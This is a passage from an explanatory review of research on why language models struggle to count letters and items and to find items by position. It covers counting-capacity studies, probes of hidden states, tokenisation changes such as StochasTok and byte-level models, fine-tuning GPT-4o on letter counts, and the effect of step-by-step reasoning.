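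ℓ(k) = c₁ ln p₁ + (k − c₁) ln(1 − p₁) + c₂ ln p₂ + (n − k − c₂) ln(1 − p₂)

Here c₁ and c₂ are the numbers of correct answers before and after the cut, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares of answers that are correct on each side. The value is higher when the cut fits the record better. The counting capacity is the cut with the highest value, as long as p₁ is above one half and p₂ is below it.

Suppose a model is right at every length up to 11 except 7, and wrong at every length from 12 to 20 except 15. A cut at 11 leaves 10 of 11 answers right before it and 1 of 9 after it, which gives a log-likelihood of ℓ = −6.5. A cut at 6, just before the first mistake, gives −9.1. The cut at 11 fits best, so the capacity is 11. The method also requires two success rates to fit the record clearly better than one. A single rate gives −13.8, so the gain is 7.3, well above the required ln 20 = 3.0.

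Guessing is very unlikely to produce a high capacity. The paper calculates that a model that always narrows the answer down to four numbers and picks one at random has less than a one in a thousand chance of being right at more than half of the first 49 lengths.

Capacity ranged from 2 items for Llama 3.2 1B to 627 for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning on, with a median of 50. Accuracy falls abruptly near a model's capacity. Claude Fable 5, with a capacity of 317, was right at least 80% of the time at 313 items and at most 20% of the time at 345. Among the models that Dai and Fan rescanned, the drop from 80% to 20% typically spanned about a tenth of the capacity. Two scans of the same model can differ by 20 to 30%, so small differences between models mean little.

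Newer models count higher on average, but some do worse than their predecessors. Median counting capacity was 27 for models released in 2024, 44 for 2025 and 56 for 2026. Over the same period, the median input limit grew from 128,000 tokens to a million. For example, with reasoning off, Claude Opus 4.6 counted to 618, but Opus 4.7 counted only to 158 and Opus 5 to 179.

### Symbols, separators and round numbers

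Changing the symbol or the separator can change a model's capacity several times over, which wouldn't happen if the model had a general-purpose counter. Dai and Fan tested 16 models on 11 ways of writing the row. These are some of the results, with reasoning on for Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 and off for the others.

| Model | a, with commas | α, with commas | a, with spaces | a, with section signs (§) |
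|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 370 | 96 | 141 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 351 | 289 | 217 | 349 |
| GPT-5.4 | 189 | 177 | 125 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 132 | 132 | 45 | 128 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89 | 84 | 42 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12 | 8 | 11 | 10 |

Claude Sonnet 5's score falls from 89 to 19 when section signs replace the commas, while Gemini 3.7 Flash's hardly changes. The number of tokens per item accounts for about 1% of the variation within each model, so it doesn't explain these shifts. The form of the text seems to matter, perhaps because models have seen many comma-separated lists and almost no lists separated by section signs.

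The ranking of the models stays much the same however the row is written. Across the 16 models, the model explained 77% of the variance in log capacity and how the row was written explained 6%. The rest was noise and interactions between the two. Those shares depend on how much the models differ. Among six open models with similar capacities, the figures were 39% and 30%.

Wrong answers beyond the capacity follow patterns too. Some are round numbers that a model gives repeatedly, and others miss the true count by a fixed amount. Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 too low in 32 of its 47 errors. When asked only for the last digit of the count, it was right at 233 of 240 lengths, up to 479 items, so it could get the last digit right even at lengths where its full count was off by a hundred. Having the models write the number in words didn't move the boundary in a consistent direction, so the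 errors don't come from writing out the digits.

Dai and Fan also tested whether models could read the row accurately by having two of them copy it into a tool call without counting. Gemini 3.7 Flash copied exactly up to 420 items, a little beyond its counting capacity of 352. Claude Sonnet 5 copied exactly up to 448 items, five times its capacity of 89. Claude therefore read the items correctly, and its errors came from totaling them. Copying is easier in one way, because the model can look back at the original row at each step to find its place.

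### Whether the count exists inside the model

Datta and colleagues found that a readout could often recover the number of letters when the model answered incorrectly, but they didn't show that the model had lost a correct count before answering. Rows of identical tokens allow a cleaner test of this.

*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) tested five small models by asking how often "apple" appears in a list of ten apples separated by spaces, where each "apple" was one token. Llama 3.2 1B answered 8, Llama 3.2 3B answered 14 and Qwen2.5 1.5B answered 8, while the two larger Qwen models answered correctly. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B answered correctly when commas separated the words. Linear readouts recovered the count well from the hidden states of all five models, including the three that got it wrong.

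To find where the wrong number came from, Venkatesh used the logit lens to read off the leading answer at each layer. In each failing model, the final wrong number became the leading answer at a feed-forward step 85 to 93% of the way through the network. In Llama 3.2 3B, the leading number was 10 before that step and 14 after it. The letter-counting study did not find this pattern, in which a correct answer leads and is then replaced by a wrong one.

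The claim fits the other two models less well. Before the step, the leading number was 12 in Llama 3.2 1B and 7 in Qwen2.5 1.5B, so the step replaced one wrong answer with another. A late step clearly affects the answer in all three models, but it displaced the right number from first place only in Llama 3.2 3B, and even there the lead changed several times over the last layers.

In a row of identical items, the count equals the length of the row. A readout that tracked only the model's position in the text would therefore score as well as one that tracked the count.

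Dai and Fan also changed the hidden states and observed the effect on the answer. They tested six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. Within the range that the models counted reliably, a readout from an early layer, rounded to a whole number, gave the exact count 69 to 96% of the time. By the last layer, the readout's accuracy had fallen by 20 to 50 percentage points.

As rows grew beyond the capacity, the early-layer readout kept rising, but in five models it rose by only 0.3 to 0.5 per added item, and the last-layer readout fell. No readout gave the exact count for these rows more than 11% of the time. Only a rough measure of length therefore stays readable beyond the capacity, and the later layers don't turn it into an answer. The researchers had fitted the readouts only to shorter rows, so the readouts could have missed a count that the models store differently in longer ones.

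The count could be read from the last token of the prompt, but editing it there almost never changed the answer, so the model wasn't using it from that position. Shifting the count at all the item positions, starting from the middle layers, had more effect in three of the six models, where the answer moved by 0.2 to 0.5 for each item of shift at the most responsive layers. In the other three, the answer hardly moved.

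The best evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers copied the hidden states of the last 8 to 12 items of one row into another row of a different length, then added more items to the end. Suppose the first row has 20 items, the second has 12, and they add 5. A model that recounts the text should answer 17 (12 + 5). A model that carries a running total forward should answer 25 (20 + 5), because the copied states contain the first row's total.

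OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave exactly the carried-forward answer in 10 of 13 cases, Gemma 4 26B in 9 of 20 and gpt-oss-120b in 7 of 18. Putting a row's own states back didn't change the answers. These models keep something like a running total and use it, at least some of the time. Nobody has shown the same for the letters inside a token.

### From fifty items to a ten-letter word

A limit near 50 can't explain why a model miscounts the r's in "strawberry", which has only ten letters. In Dai and Fan's test, where each item was a separate token, GPT-4 had a capacity of 46 and the versions of GPT-4o ranged from 34 to 50.

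Most models had more capacity than they needed to count the letters in a word, but a few came closer to the limit. Llama 3.2 1B had a capacity of 2, so it could fail on almost any word, and two versions of DeepSeek V3.2 had capacities of only 10 and 12 without reasoning. Unusual text can also bring a model's capacity below ten. Llama 4 Maverick counted 55 items when the item was "a" but only 5 when it was "aa".

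Unlike a row of a's, a word also contains letters that the model must leave out of the count. A model can count a row of identical items from its length alone, but in "strawberry" it has to separate three r's from seven other letters.

Dai and Fan tested this by scattering a target item among distractors and varying the number of targets and the total length independently. When asked directly, the six open models were right only 10 to 48% of the time, although every count was far below what they could reach in a plain row. Readouts could recover the number of targets separately from the total length, so the models did represent the two separately. The readouts gave the exact number in only 19 to 29% of cases, which beat the models' own answers for three of the six, but they came within one of it in 43 to 86%. As with long rows, the models seem to have had a rough count more often than an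 exact one.

A single distractor can cause a miscount. When Venkatesh replaced the fifth of the ten apples with "banana" and kept the spaces, all five models gave the wrong number of apples, including the two that had counted ten correctly. Qwen2.5 3B answered 10, as it would if it counted every word in the list regardless of what the word was. Both of the larger Qwen models detected a lone banana only when it came first or last in the list.

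These results support the counting view, because every item was a separate token and the models still failed at small counts. It is less clear how far the results apply to "strawberry". The six open models had capacities between 27 and 75 in their local tests, so the mixed rows could be several times longer than an English word. Short lists seem to be much easier for large models. GPT-4 counted words in sentences almost perfectly in Shin and Kaneko's tests, and the seven *CharBench* models counted hidden letters correctly 77% of the time on average in strings of 4 to 10 characters. A model that does well on short visible lists and badly on short words probably also has some trouble with the spelling.

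Long's side of the LessWrong argument also depends on the suggestion that recalling a spelling and counting its letters is too much for a model to do at once. Dai and Fan tested something loosely similar by having a model do another task in the same reply as the count. Claude Sonnet 5 counted to 95 on average when counting was its only task, and to 63 when it also had to follow a chain of pointers from word to word. Two control tasks of similar length lowered its count only to 85 and 88.

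Gemini 3.7 Flash's counting limit fell from 357 items to 291 when it also had to apply a rule to a grid, but its scans varied so much that this drop wasn't clearly larger than the drop to 324 with a control text. A second task can reduce how far a model can count. Both models' limits stayed far above ten items, though recalling letters from memory may interfere with counting more than following a chain of pointers does.

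### Finding an item by its position

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *The Position Curse*, ran the same kind of control for indexing tasks, testing whether models could find an item by its position when every item was visible. They used lists of 5, 10 and 20 items. Each item in the letter lists was one token, but items in the word lists had several, so only the letter lists are a strict control for tokenisation.

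They built their questions from four operations. For the list K, D, R, M, T, the operations give these answers:

| Operation | Example question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| nth from the start | What is the second letter? | D |
| nth from the end | What is the second letter from the end? | M |
| n after an item | What comes two places after D? | M |
| n before an item | What comes two places before T? | R |

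If S is the list, L its length and r the position of the named item, the answers are S[n], S[L − n + 1], S[r + n] and S[r − n]. The researchers also asked each question in reverse, naming an item and asking for its position. Three solved examples before every question showed the model whether to count from 0 or 1. The models answered directly except when the researchers were testing reasoning.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues first checked whether the models could handle lists of this length by asking how many items each list contained. The Qwen3.5 model with 2 billion parameters was right 78% of the time, the 4-billion version 96% and the 9-billion version 100%. Larger models made almost no mistakes. This agrees with Dai and Fan, who measured a capacity of 35 for Qwen3.5 9B, well above 20 items.

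Finding an item by its position was much harder. With 20 letters, Qwen3.5 9B correctly named the nth letter from the start 83.9% of the time and the nth letter from the end 16.1%. The 2-billion-parameter version scored 22.9% and 5.8%. Picking a letter at random would score 5%. A model that always got the last two letters right and guessed at the other 18 would score 14.5%, so when counting from the end, even the 9-billion model may have been able to identify little more than the last few letters.

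When Qwen3.5 4B had to count from the end of a ten-letter list, it tended to give the same few answers whichever position it was asked for. When it counted from the start, its wrong answers were mostly close to the right one.

Qwen3.5 9B gave the correct length every time and usually found the right letter when counting from the start. Because the length is enough to convert a position from the end into one from the start, combining these two abilities without error would have given it a score of about 84% from the end too. The gap therefore can't come from an inability to find the length. The model can do both parts of the calculation but doesn't combine them in a direct answer.

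Models also struggled with positions relative to another item. Qwen3.5 9B was right 15.2% of the time when asked how far one letter stood from another in a 20-letter list. Other model families did better. Larger Gemma and GPT models had nearly perfect scores when counting from the start, but remained unreliable when counting from the end or from another item.

This matches the trouble Moroni and colleagues' models had finding the word before a given word, and the failures on Shin and Kaneko's Giza question. Spelling hardly mattered in either task.

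### What larger commercial models did

Claude Opus 4.6, a commercial Anthropic model, also made errors on much shorter lists. Given four letters such as X, V, Z, Y and asked for the second-to-last, it was wrong 27% of the time when answering directly. Neither letters hidden inside tokens nor a long count can explain these errors.

A second example is weaker. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues gave the same model Python code with two branches, one for each status code, and asked it to repeat the second-to-last branch. It chose the wrong one. But the question may have been unclear about what counted as a branch, because each branch covered two lines of code and the paper's summary describes the snippet as having two lines.

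The researchers also tested Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 on 20-letter lists. These commercial models, too, were substantially less accurate at finding items from the end than from the start. Newer models have since replaced those tested, so these results don't show how well the best current systems would do.

Letting models write out their reasoning affected counting capacity unevenly in one study and did not change the median. In the other study, it helped the larger Qwen models find positions far more than the smaller ones.

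The position results show that counting items and finding an item by its position are separate abilities, though the counting view tends to treat them as one. A model can count the items in a list correctly and still be unable to identify the fourth from the end. Hidden spelling adds to this difficulty when a question asks for the nth letter of a word from the start, but a model may fail to find the nth letter from the end even if it can spell the word correctly.

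### Why position is hard to look up

Attention by itself does not account for the order of tokens, so developers add position information, called a position encoding. An absolute encoding numbers the tokens from the start of the text, while a relative encoding gives the distance between two tokens.

Absolute and relative position encodings both count in tokens, and Golovneva, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Contextual Position Encoding* that this is the wrong unit for many questions. A word can be one token or several, and a sentence can have ten tokens or hundreds, so "the third word" or "the last sentence" isn't a fixed number of tokens away. They gave GPT-4 two sentences from *Alice in Wonderland* and asked how often "Alice" appears in the last one. GPT-4 answered "once", although the name appears only in the first sentence.

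They also show why a simple attention step has trouble finding the last occurrence of something. In such a step, a token's score is the sum of a content part and a position part. Suppose an x scores Δ more than other tokens because it is what the model is looking for. To prefer the latest x over earlier ones, the model must also take off at least δ for every step back. An x that lies i steps back then has an advantage over the newest token of at most

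Δ − iδ

Once i is greater than Δ/δ, the newest token gets more attention than the x. If Δ is 5 and δ is 0.5, this happens when i exceeds 10. The derivation shows a difficulty for one simplified step, but it doesn't establish a limit on whole models, because real models have many layers and can combine several such steps.

The researchers' alternative lets the model decide which tokens to count when measuring distance. Each earlier token gets a value between 0 and 1, and the distance to a token is the sum of the values from that token to the current one. If only full stops get a 1, the distance is measured in sentences. The researchers tested this on small models that had to read a list of instructions, each of which reset a variable, added one to it or did nothing, and then give a variable's final value. With three variables, the error rate was 67.6% for absolute encoding, 17.8% for relative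 encoding and 1.2% for the new method.

This argument fits lists of words better than lists of letters. In a list of single letters separated by commas, the nth letter is always the same number of tokens from the start, so something else must explain why models struggle there.

Ordinary text may give language models little practice at looking up items by position. To work out whom "him" refers to, a model looks for a matching person, wherever that person was mentioned. It seldom needs to find the 17th token. *Your Context Is Not an Array* (Ebrahimi, Panchal and Memisevic, 2024) compared lookup by content with lookup by position, using a puzzle about running totals.

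The model reads a row of 0s and 1s and writes, for each position, whether the number of 1s so far is odd (1) or even (0). For 1 0 1 1, the answer is 1 1 0 1. To write the third digit, the model needs the second digit, which it has just written, and the third item of the row, which it must find by its position. The researchers trained small models of 350 to 560 million parameters on rows of 10 to 20 items and tested them on rows of up to 60.

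The models failed on rows longer than those in training, and after the 20th item their attention no longer focused on the right one. When the format put each item directly before its answer, so that the models never had to look one up, they performed perfectly on rows of up to 60 items. They did equally well when the researchers put a random word before each item and the same word before the corresponding place in the answer, which let the models find the item by looking for the word. Labels that didn't match, or one symbol repeated everywhere, didn't help.

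Numbering the items 1, 2, 3 and so on also failed on longer rows, perhaps because the model's training had never used numbers above 20 as labels. Labels didn't help models that started from random values instead of being pretrained on ordinary text, so models seem to learn from language how to find items by content. The models were tiny by present standards, so the result is better evidence of where the weakness comes from than of how large it is today.

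Zhang, Xiong and colleagues suggest a possible reason why models do worse when counting from the end of a list than from the start. As a model reads a list, it may mark each item with its number from the start. It could then get the length from the number on the last item, and find the nth item by looking for the one marked n. To count from the end, it would have to find the number on the last item and subtract from it.

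They suggest that the subtraction is hard because of rotary position encoding, a common way to encode relative position. It rotates the numbers that attention compares by an amount that depends on position, but doesn't add the position itself to the hidden state. They didn't test any part of this explanation.

The parts of the conjecture are hard to reconcile. If every item carries its own number, the numbers needed for the subtraction are already in the hidden states, regardless of the position encoding. Dai and Fan's results suggest they are, since a readout could recover the running count from each item in a row.

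A relative encoding should also help with some questions about the end of a list. When the list comes last in the prompt, the second-to-last letter is always the same short distance back, so a model could learn to look there. The more likely obstacle is that training has rarely required this kind of lookup. Extra training on position questions improved the average score in all four model families that Zhang, Xiong and colleagues tried, and part of the gain carried over to list indexing in Python.

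## What happens when the tokeniser or the training is changed

Cosma and colleagues' small models learned letter tasks much sooner when they had access to the letters in each token. Other researchers have changed a model's input in other ways, or trained a model directly on letter questions, and measured what improved.

### What CUTE measures

The usual yardstick for such changes is *CUTE*, whose letter tasks look like this:

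| Task | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | Spell out "there". | t h e r e |
| Inverse spelling | Write the word "t h e r e". | there |
| Containment | Is there a c in "there"? | no |
| Insertion | Add b after every e in "there". | thebreb |
| Deletion | Delete every e in "there". | thr |
| Substitution | Replace every e with a in "there". | thara |
| Swapping | Swap t and r in "there". | rhete |

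The last five tasks also have a version that uses whole words in a sentence. In two more tasks, the model picks which of two words is closer to a given word, by spelling in one task and by meaning in the other. Each question comes with four solved examples.

Lukas Edman, Helmut Schmid and Alexander Fraser, who built the benchmark, tested open models with 7 to 132 billion parameters in 2024. The models spelled words very well, but many could not reliably say whether a word contained a given letter. Most did no better than chance at choosing which of two words was spelled more like a third. The gap between letter and whole-word tasks was widest for insertion, where Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model from Cohere, scored 72.8 points lower when inserting letters than when inserting words. All the test words were among the 1,000 most frequent, so rarer words might have been harder.

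None of the CUTE tasks requires a model to count letters or find the letter at a given position. A high CUTE score is evidence that a model can access and change the letters in its tokens, but not that it can count the r's in "strawberry" or find the word's seventh letter.

### Splitting tokens at random

StochasTok, which Sims and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, keeps the tokeniser and its token list and changes only the training text:

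1. Tokenise the text as usual, giving n tokens.
2. Pick one of the tokens at random. If its letters can form two shorter tokens that are both on the list, put such a pair in its place. Otherwise leave it alone.
3. Repeat step 2 p × n times, where p is usually 0.1.

Suppose the tokeniser's vocabulary contains h, u, g, b, hu, ug, hug and bug. The token "hug" can be split into h | ug or hu | g, and a later step may split "ug" again to give h | u | g. "Bug" can first be split only into b | ug, because "bu" isn't in the vocabulary. The model therefore sees the same word split in several ways, which encourages it to learn the letters they share.

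Each successful step adds one token, so with p = 0.1 the text grows by at most a tenth. An older method, BPE-dropout, skips some of the tokeniser's merges at random. It has to tokenise the text from scratch and can produce tokens that aren't in the model's vocabulary, which makes it awkward to use on an existing model.

Sims and colleagues trained models with 50 million parameters on web text, using ordinary tokens, BPE-dropout or StochasTok. They then trained every model, now with ordinary tokens, on six kinds of multiple-choice question, such as which of "reason", "step", "continent" and "their" has the most n's, or which of four words is longest. The StochasTok model quickly became almost perfect, BPE-dropout helped less, and the model trained only on ordinary tokens never reached high accuracy. The StochasTok model also did far better on CUTE, and its scores on general language benchmarks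 were no worse.

This is good evidence for the tokenisation view. All the models had the same training on the same questions, split in the same way, so the difference must come from what they had learned about their tokens beforehand. The near-perfect scores also suggest that even a tiny model can compare small counts once it has the spelling.

Developers can introduce random splitting late in training. Sims and colleagues took a model that had trained for 30,000 steps on ordinary tokens and trained it for 2,000 more with random splits, after which it answered the letter questions almost perfectly. It did not reach that level when the extra 2,000 steps used ordinary tokens. Random splitting also improved OpenAI's GPT-2.

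The experiments covered only English and models that are tiny by present standards. Every model was also trained on letter questions before the test, so the results don't show whether random splitting would help a model without that training.

### Reading bytes instead of tokens

A more drastic change is to remove the token list. Computers store text as bytes, each with one of 256 possible values. An English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character usually takes three. A byte-level model reads and writes bytes directly, so it receives each letter of an English word separately. Its sequences are longer, since a typical token covers about four bytes.

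In *Byte Language Models* (2026), Wang, Luo and colleagues trained byte-level and token-based models from scratch on about the same amount of text, at five sizes from 200 million to 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned both kinds on a mixture that included CUTE-style tasks. Average CUTE scores were 69.9% to 80.8% for the token-based models and 99.2% to 99.9% for the byte-level ones. The table breaks down the results for the largest pair.

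| Task | Tokens, letters in words | Tokens, letters in random strings | Tokens, whole words | Bytes, letters in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | 78.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Insertion | 31.5% | 95.1% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Deletion | 41.1% | 99.0% | 98.1% | 100% |
| Substitution | 32.0% | 94.8% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Swapping | 18.0% | 89.5% | 98.8% | 100% |

(Wang and colleagues rescaled the containment scores so that guessing earns zero.)

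The token-based model could follow all five instructions. It inserted letters correctly into random strings, which tokenisers cut into short pieces, and it inserted words into sentences. It failed on letters inside ordinary words, which the tokeniser mostly keeps whole. Random strings such as "bdj" may also be shorter than the words, and so easier. The byte-level models had two training aids that the token-based ones lacked, but better training in general would not explain a gap confined to letters in ordinary words.

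A natural experiment supports the same conclusion. On *EXECUTE* (2025), a multilingual version of *CUTE*, ordinary token-based models score close to 100% in Amharic, although their training data contains little of it. *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) suggests this is because tokenisers usually have no merged tokens for the Amharic script, so the models process it byte by byte.

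### Patches bring part of the problem back

Because byte sequences are so long, most large byte-level models don't process every byte in every layer. The Byte Latent Transformer, built at Meta (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024), groups bytes into patches of varying length. A patch ends where the next byte becomes hard to predict. A few layers at the start and end of the network work on single bytes, and the many layers between them work on patches. Pagnoni and colleagues trained versions with up to 8 billion parameters and matched the general performance of token-based models.

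Edman and Fraser report that the Byte Latent Transformer averages only 54.1% on CUTE. *EXECUTE* notes that it outperformed comparable token-based models, so reading bytes helped, but its score is still far below the near-perfect result one might expect from a system that receives every letter.

To find out whether the patches were to blame, Edman and Fraser trained small models that differed in how many layers worked on bytes and how many on whole words. They trained each model on ordinary text, then gave it one of two kinds of further training. One consisted only of CUTE tasks, with 500 examples of each. The other was ordinary text with 1% of CUTE tasks mixed in. These are the CUTE scores for some of the models with 24 layers:

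| Model | After CUTE tasks only | After 1% CUTE tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All layers on bytes | 97.5% | 55.8% |
| 11 byte layers, 12 word layers, 1 byte layer | 91.7% | 51.2% |
| 1 byte layer, 18 word layers, 5 byte layers | 92.0% | 17.8% |
| Ordinary tokens | 46.4% | 33.1% |

The third design is the closest to the Byte Latent Transformer, and after mixed training it did worse than the model with ordinary tokens. Processing bytes mattered most in the attention step. A 12-layer model with ten word-level layers in the middle scored 0% after training only on CUTE. The score rose to 64.0% when attention in those ten layers used bytes instead, but only to 1.4% when the feed-forward step did.

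Access to the letters made the tasks learnable, but the all-byte model still needed practice. It received every letter in both conditions, yet its score fell by over 40 points when CUTE tasks made up only 1% of its further training. The token-based model stayed below 50% even when all of its further training was on CUTE tasks.

### Converting an existing model

Training a large byte-level model from scratch is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to convert existing token-based models, a process they call byteification. *Retrofitting language models to operate over bytes* (Benjamin Minixhofer and colleagues, *Nature*, October 2026) describes one method. It needs less than 1% of the training that a byte-level model would normally take, according to a statement from LMU Munich, one of the universities involved (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

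Ai2's *Introducing Bolmo* (2025) describes how the research institute Ai2 converted its own Olmo 3, which has 7 billion parameters. The converted model, Bolmo, handles text in four steps:

1. A small network reads the bytes.
2. A second small network decides where to place the boundaries between patches, and the model pools the bytes between two boundaries into one patch.
3. The original layers of Olmo 3 process the patches much as they used to process tokens.
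4. Another small network turns the result back into bytes and predicts the next one.

Ai2 first froze the original layers and trained only the new parts to imitate the token-based model, on 9.8 billion tokens of text. It then unfroze everything and trained on another 39.3 billion tokens. The text included a small amount of material aimed at letter skills.

Bolmo came close to Olmo 3 on general benchmarks and beat it by nearly 20 points on an average of letter tasks. Edman and Fraser report a much smaller gain on CUTE alone, from 72.9% for the equivalent token-based model to 78.6%, or about a fifth fewer errors. The two comparisons may use different baselines, and Ai2 also evaluated Bolmo on EXECUTE, which covers other languages. Edman and Fraser attribute the modest CUTE score partly to a lack of practice, since CUTE tasks made up only about 0.04% of the text used in the conversion.

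Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *One Byte, One Token*, went further and converted a model without using patches. They started from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, whose token list already contained an entry for each of the 256 bytes. They deleted nearly everything else, cutting the list from 248,320 entries to 384, and left the other weights as they were. They then retrained the model for about 179 hours on eight graphics processors, first on dictionary entries and dialogue and later mostly on Wikipedia text. These are some of its CUTE scores without written reasoning:

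| Task | Original | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 100% | 100% |
| Letter containment | 83.8% | 94.0% |
| Letter deletion | 67.5% | 82.8% |
| Letter substitution | 37.2% | 71.2% |
| Letter insertion | 21.2% | 44.2% |
| Word insertion | 98.0% | 98.2% |
| Average of all 14 tasks | 75.2% | 84.0% |

The converted model got about a third fewer questions wrong. But it still failed more than half of the letter insertions, even though it received every letter separately and could do the same task with words. Wang and colleagues' byte-level models, which had been trained on such tasks, almost never failed them. The converted model may also rebuild whole words in its early layers, as Yang and colleagues' token-based models did.

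### Counting and position without tokens

CUTE has no letter-counting or "nth letter" questions, but Zhang, Tong and colleagues also wrote 15 tasks about Chinese characters, including counting characters, finding the nth one, giving a character's position and reversing text. On those four tasks, the original model scored between 6% and 23%, and the byte-level version between 25% and 37%. Both models answered without written reasoning.

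Chinese is an unusual test of the tokenisation view because 64% of the original tokeniser's tokens on Chinese Wikipedia are single characters. The original model therefore often received the characters one at a time and still could not count or locate them. The byte-level version uses three tokens for each character, so it has to group the bytes before it can count characters. It scored higher than the original, but most of the errors remained, as the counting view predicts. The result is for one model and for Chinese, so it doesn't show how well a byte-level model trained from scratch would count the r's in English words.

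The model also lost some knowledge in the conversion. Its accuracy fell from 96.5% to 57.5% at picking which of four characters sounds the same as a given one, and from 63.0% to 47.0% on questions about the number of strokes in a character. A character with its own token has one embedding to which the model can attach a pronunciation. After the conversion, the model had to relearn that link from a sequence of three bytes. Tokens make facts about a whole unit easier to store, even though they make a word's letters hard to access.

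### Training GPT-4o to count r's

The third option is to keep the tokeniser and train the model on the task. Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?*, asked GPT-4o how many r's there were in each of 7,790 English words, and it got 15.25% wrong. They then fine-tuned it on a different set of 7,790 words with the correct counts, and its error rate on the first set fell to 0.74%, or 57 mistakes.

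They repeated this with a and m, and tested each version on all three letters. The table shows the error rates.

| Model | Counting r | Counting a | Counting m |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.25% | 12.98% | 11.77% |
| Trained on r | 0.74% | 12.61% | 1.60% |
| Trained on a | 8.42% | 0.44% | 4.85% |
| Trained on m | 5.28% | 13.00% | 0.55% |

Conde and colleagues suggest that the model learned how many r's each token contains. The training and test words were different, but they must have shared many tokens, so this could explain much of the improvement on r. It can't explain why training on r removed most of the errors on m, because learning that "berry" has two r's gives no information about m's. GPT-4o probably already had much of the information it needed to count m's, and the training taught it to use that information.

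The letter a is an exception. Training on r or m did not reduce GPT-4o's errors on a, but training on a itself nearly eliminated them. If the model had learned a general way of counting letters, a should have improved as well. Conde and colleagues don't explain the difference. GPT-4o may have had poorer information about a's, so that it had to learn those counts token by token.

The experiment tested only letter counting, so it doesn't show whether the fine-tuned models also got better at spelling words or naming the seventh letter. Xu and Ma's practice experiment with Llama 3 suggests that such gains may be narrow.

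GPT-4o's letter-counting error rate fell below 1% without a change of tokeniser. A large model that reads tokens can therefore learn to count letters in ordinary words, and GPT-4o's original errors reflect its training. Training was not enough for Wang and colleagues' token-based models, which still failed most letter insertions after practising them. However, those models were much smaller than GPT-4o, and inserting letters requires more than outputting a number.

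### Why most models still read tokens

Speed is the main reason. On the same graphics processor, Zhang, Tong and colleagues' converted model wrote Chinese at about a quarter of the original's speed and took 6.5 times as long to read a 64,000-byte prompt. In Edman and Fraser's 24-layer comparison, the token-based model trained 3.2 times as fast as the all-byte model and ran 3.6 times as fast.

Wang and colleagues' byte-level models predicted text better than token-based models with the same number of parameters, but they used more computation. With the same computing budget for training, the token-based models were always better. Running a token-based model's layers four times closed most of the gap between models of equal size, which suggests that much of the byte-level advantage on ordinary text came from the extra computation.

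Patches recover much of the speed. Ai2 reports that Bolmo writes about 125 bytes a second, against about 150 for the corresponding token-based model. Edman and Fraser's results suggest that patches also weaken letter skills, though the effect depends on the design. Their best 24-layer mixed model kept its word-level layers late in the network. Wang and colleagues similarly found that seven late layers of a 28-layer byte-level model could work on groups of about four bytes with little loss.

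Another way to save time is to have a small model draft several bytes ahead and the large one check them together. Many bytes are easy to guess, such as those at the end of a long word, so the drafts are usually right. In Wang and colleagues' simulation, the large byte-level model accepted an average of 9.5 bytes per check, the same amount of text as its token-based counterpart did, but each check still had to process more positions than with tokens.

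Byte-level models have their own problems. Zhang, Tong and colleagues' model could produce byte sequences that don't form valid characters, and it was prone to repeating itself, so they added a program that blocks invalid bytes and breaks loops. The model also lost 4 to 6 points on a Chinese exam benchmark and, when it answered without written reasoning, on following instructions.

The benefit of byte-level processing shrinks when a model writes out its reasoning. With reasoning switched on, Zhang, Tong and colleagues' original model scored 89.4% on CUTE, and their byte-level version scored 91.2%.

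## What step-by-step reasoning fixes and what it does not

Zhang, Tong and colleagues' CUTE results suggest that written reasoning can provide much of the benefit of a new tokeniser, though each answer takes more computation. Reasoning doesn't help with some counting and position questions, and these show what it contributes on the others.

### Why writing the word out helps

Suppose a model writes "strawberry" one letter per line, numbers the lines and keeps a running count of the r's.

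| Line | Letter | r's so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | s | 0 |
| 2 | t | 0 |
| 3 | r | 1 |
| 4 | a | 1 |
| 5 | w | 1 |
| 6 | b | 1 |
| 7 | e | 1 |
| 8 | r | 2 |
| 9 | r | 3 |
| 10 | y | 3 |

When a model spells out a word with one letter on each numbered line, each letter is its own token. To count the r's, the model only has to recall one letter at a time, check whether it is an r and update the running count from the line above. It can find the seventh letter by looking for the label 7, which models do well. To find the fourth letter from the end, it subtracts three from the last line number and looks up that line.

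Writing out a word's letters before counting them still depends on correct spelling, because a model can count the letters of a misspelled word correctly and get the wrong answer. The method should therefore help a model that spells well, such as Llama 3, more than one that spells poorly, such as Amber.

Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, examined what changes inside a model when it lists items before counting them. They scattered 1 to 20 short records through passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens and asked models how many there were. In the shortest passages, the median accuracy of direct answers was 100% for three records, 30% for ten and 0% for twenty. In 12 comparisons, reasoning raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points over all counts and lengths.

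When Qwen3 8B answered directly, a group of attention heads attended to all the records at once just before the model wrote the number. Switching those heads off changed its answer by an average of 54.5% of the true count, against 4.0% for randomly chosen heads in the same layers. When the model reasoned, it listed the records one by one, and the heads attended mainly to the next record on the list. A simple classifier correctly predicted the running count from a record's hidden state 46% of the time without reasoning, and from the hidden states of items in the model's written list 98% of the time.

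This is only indirect evidence about letters, because the records were whole lines in a long passage. Still, it fits the contrast Hiraoka and Inui's results suggested between spelling a word out and answering immediately.

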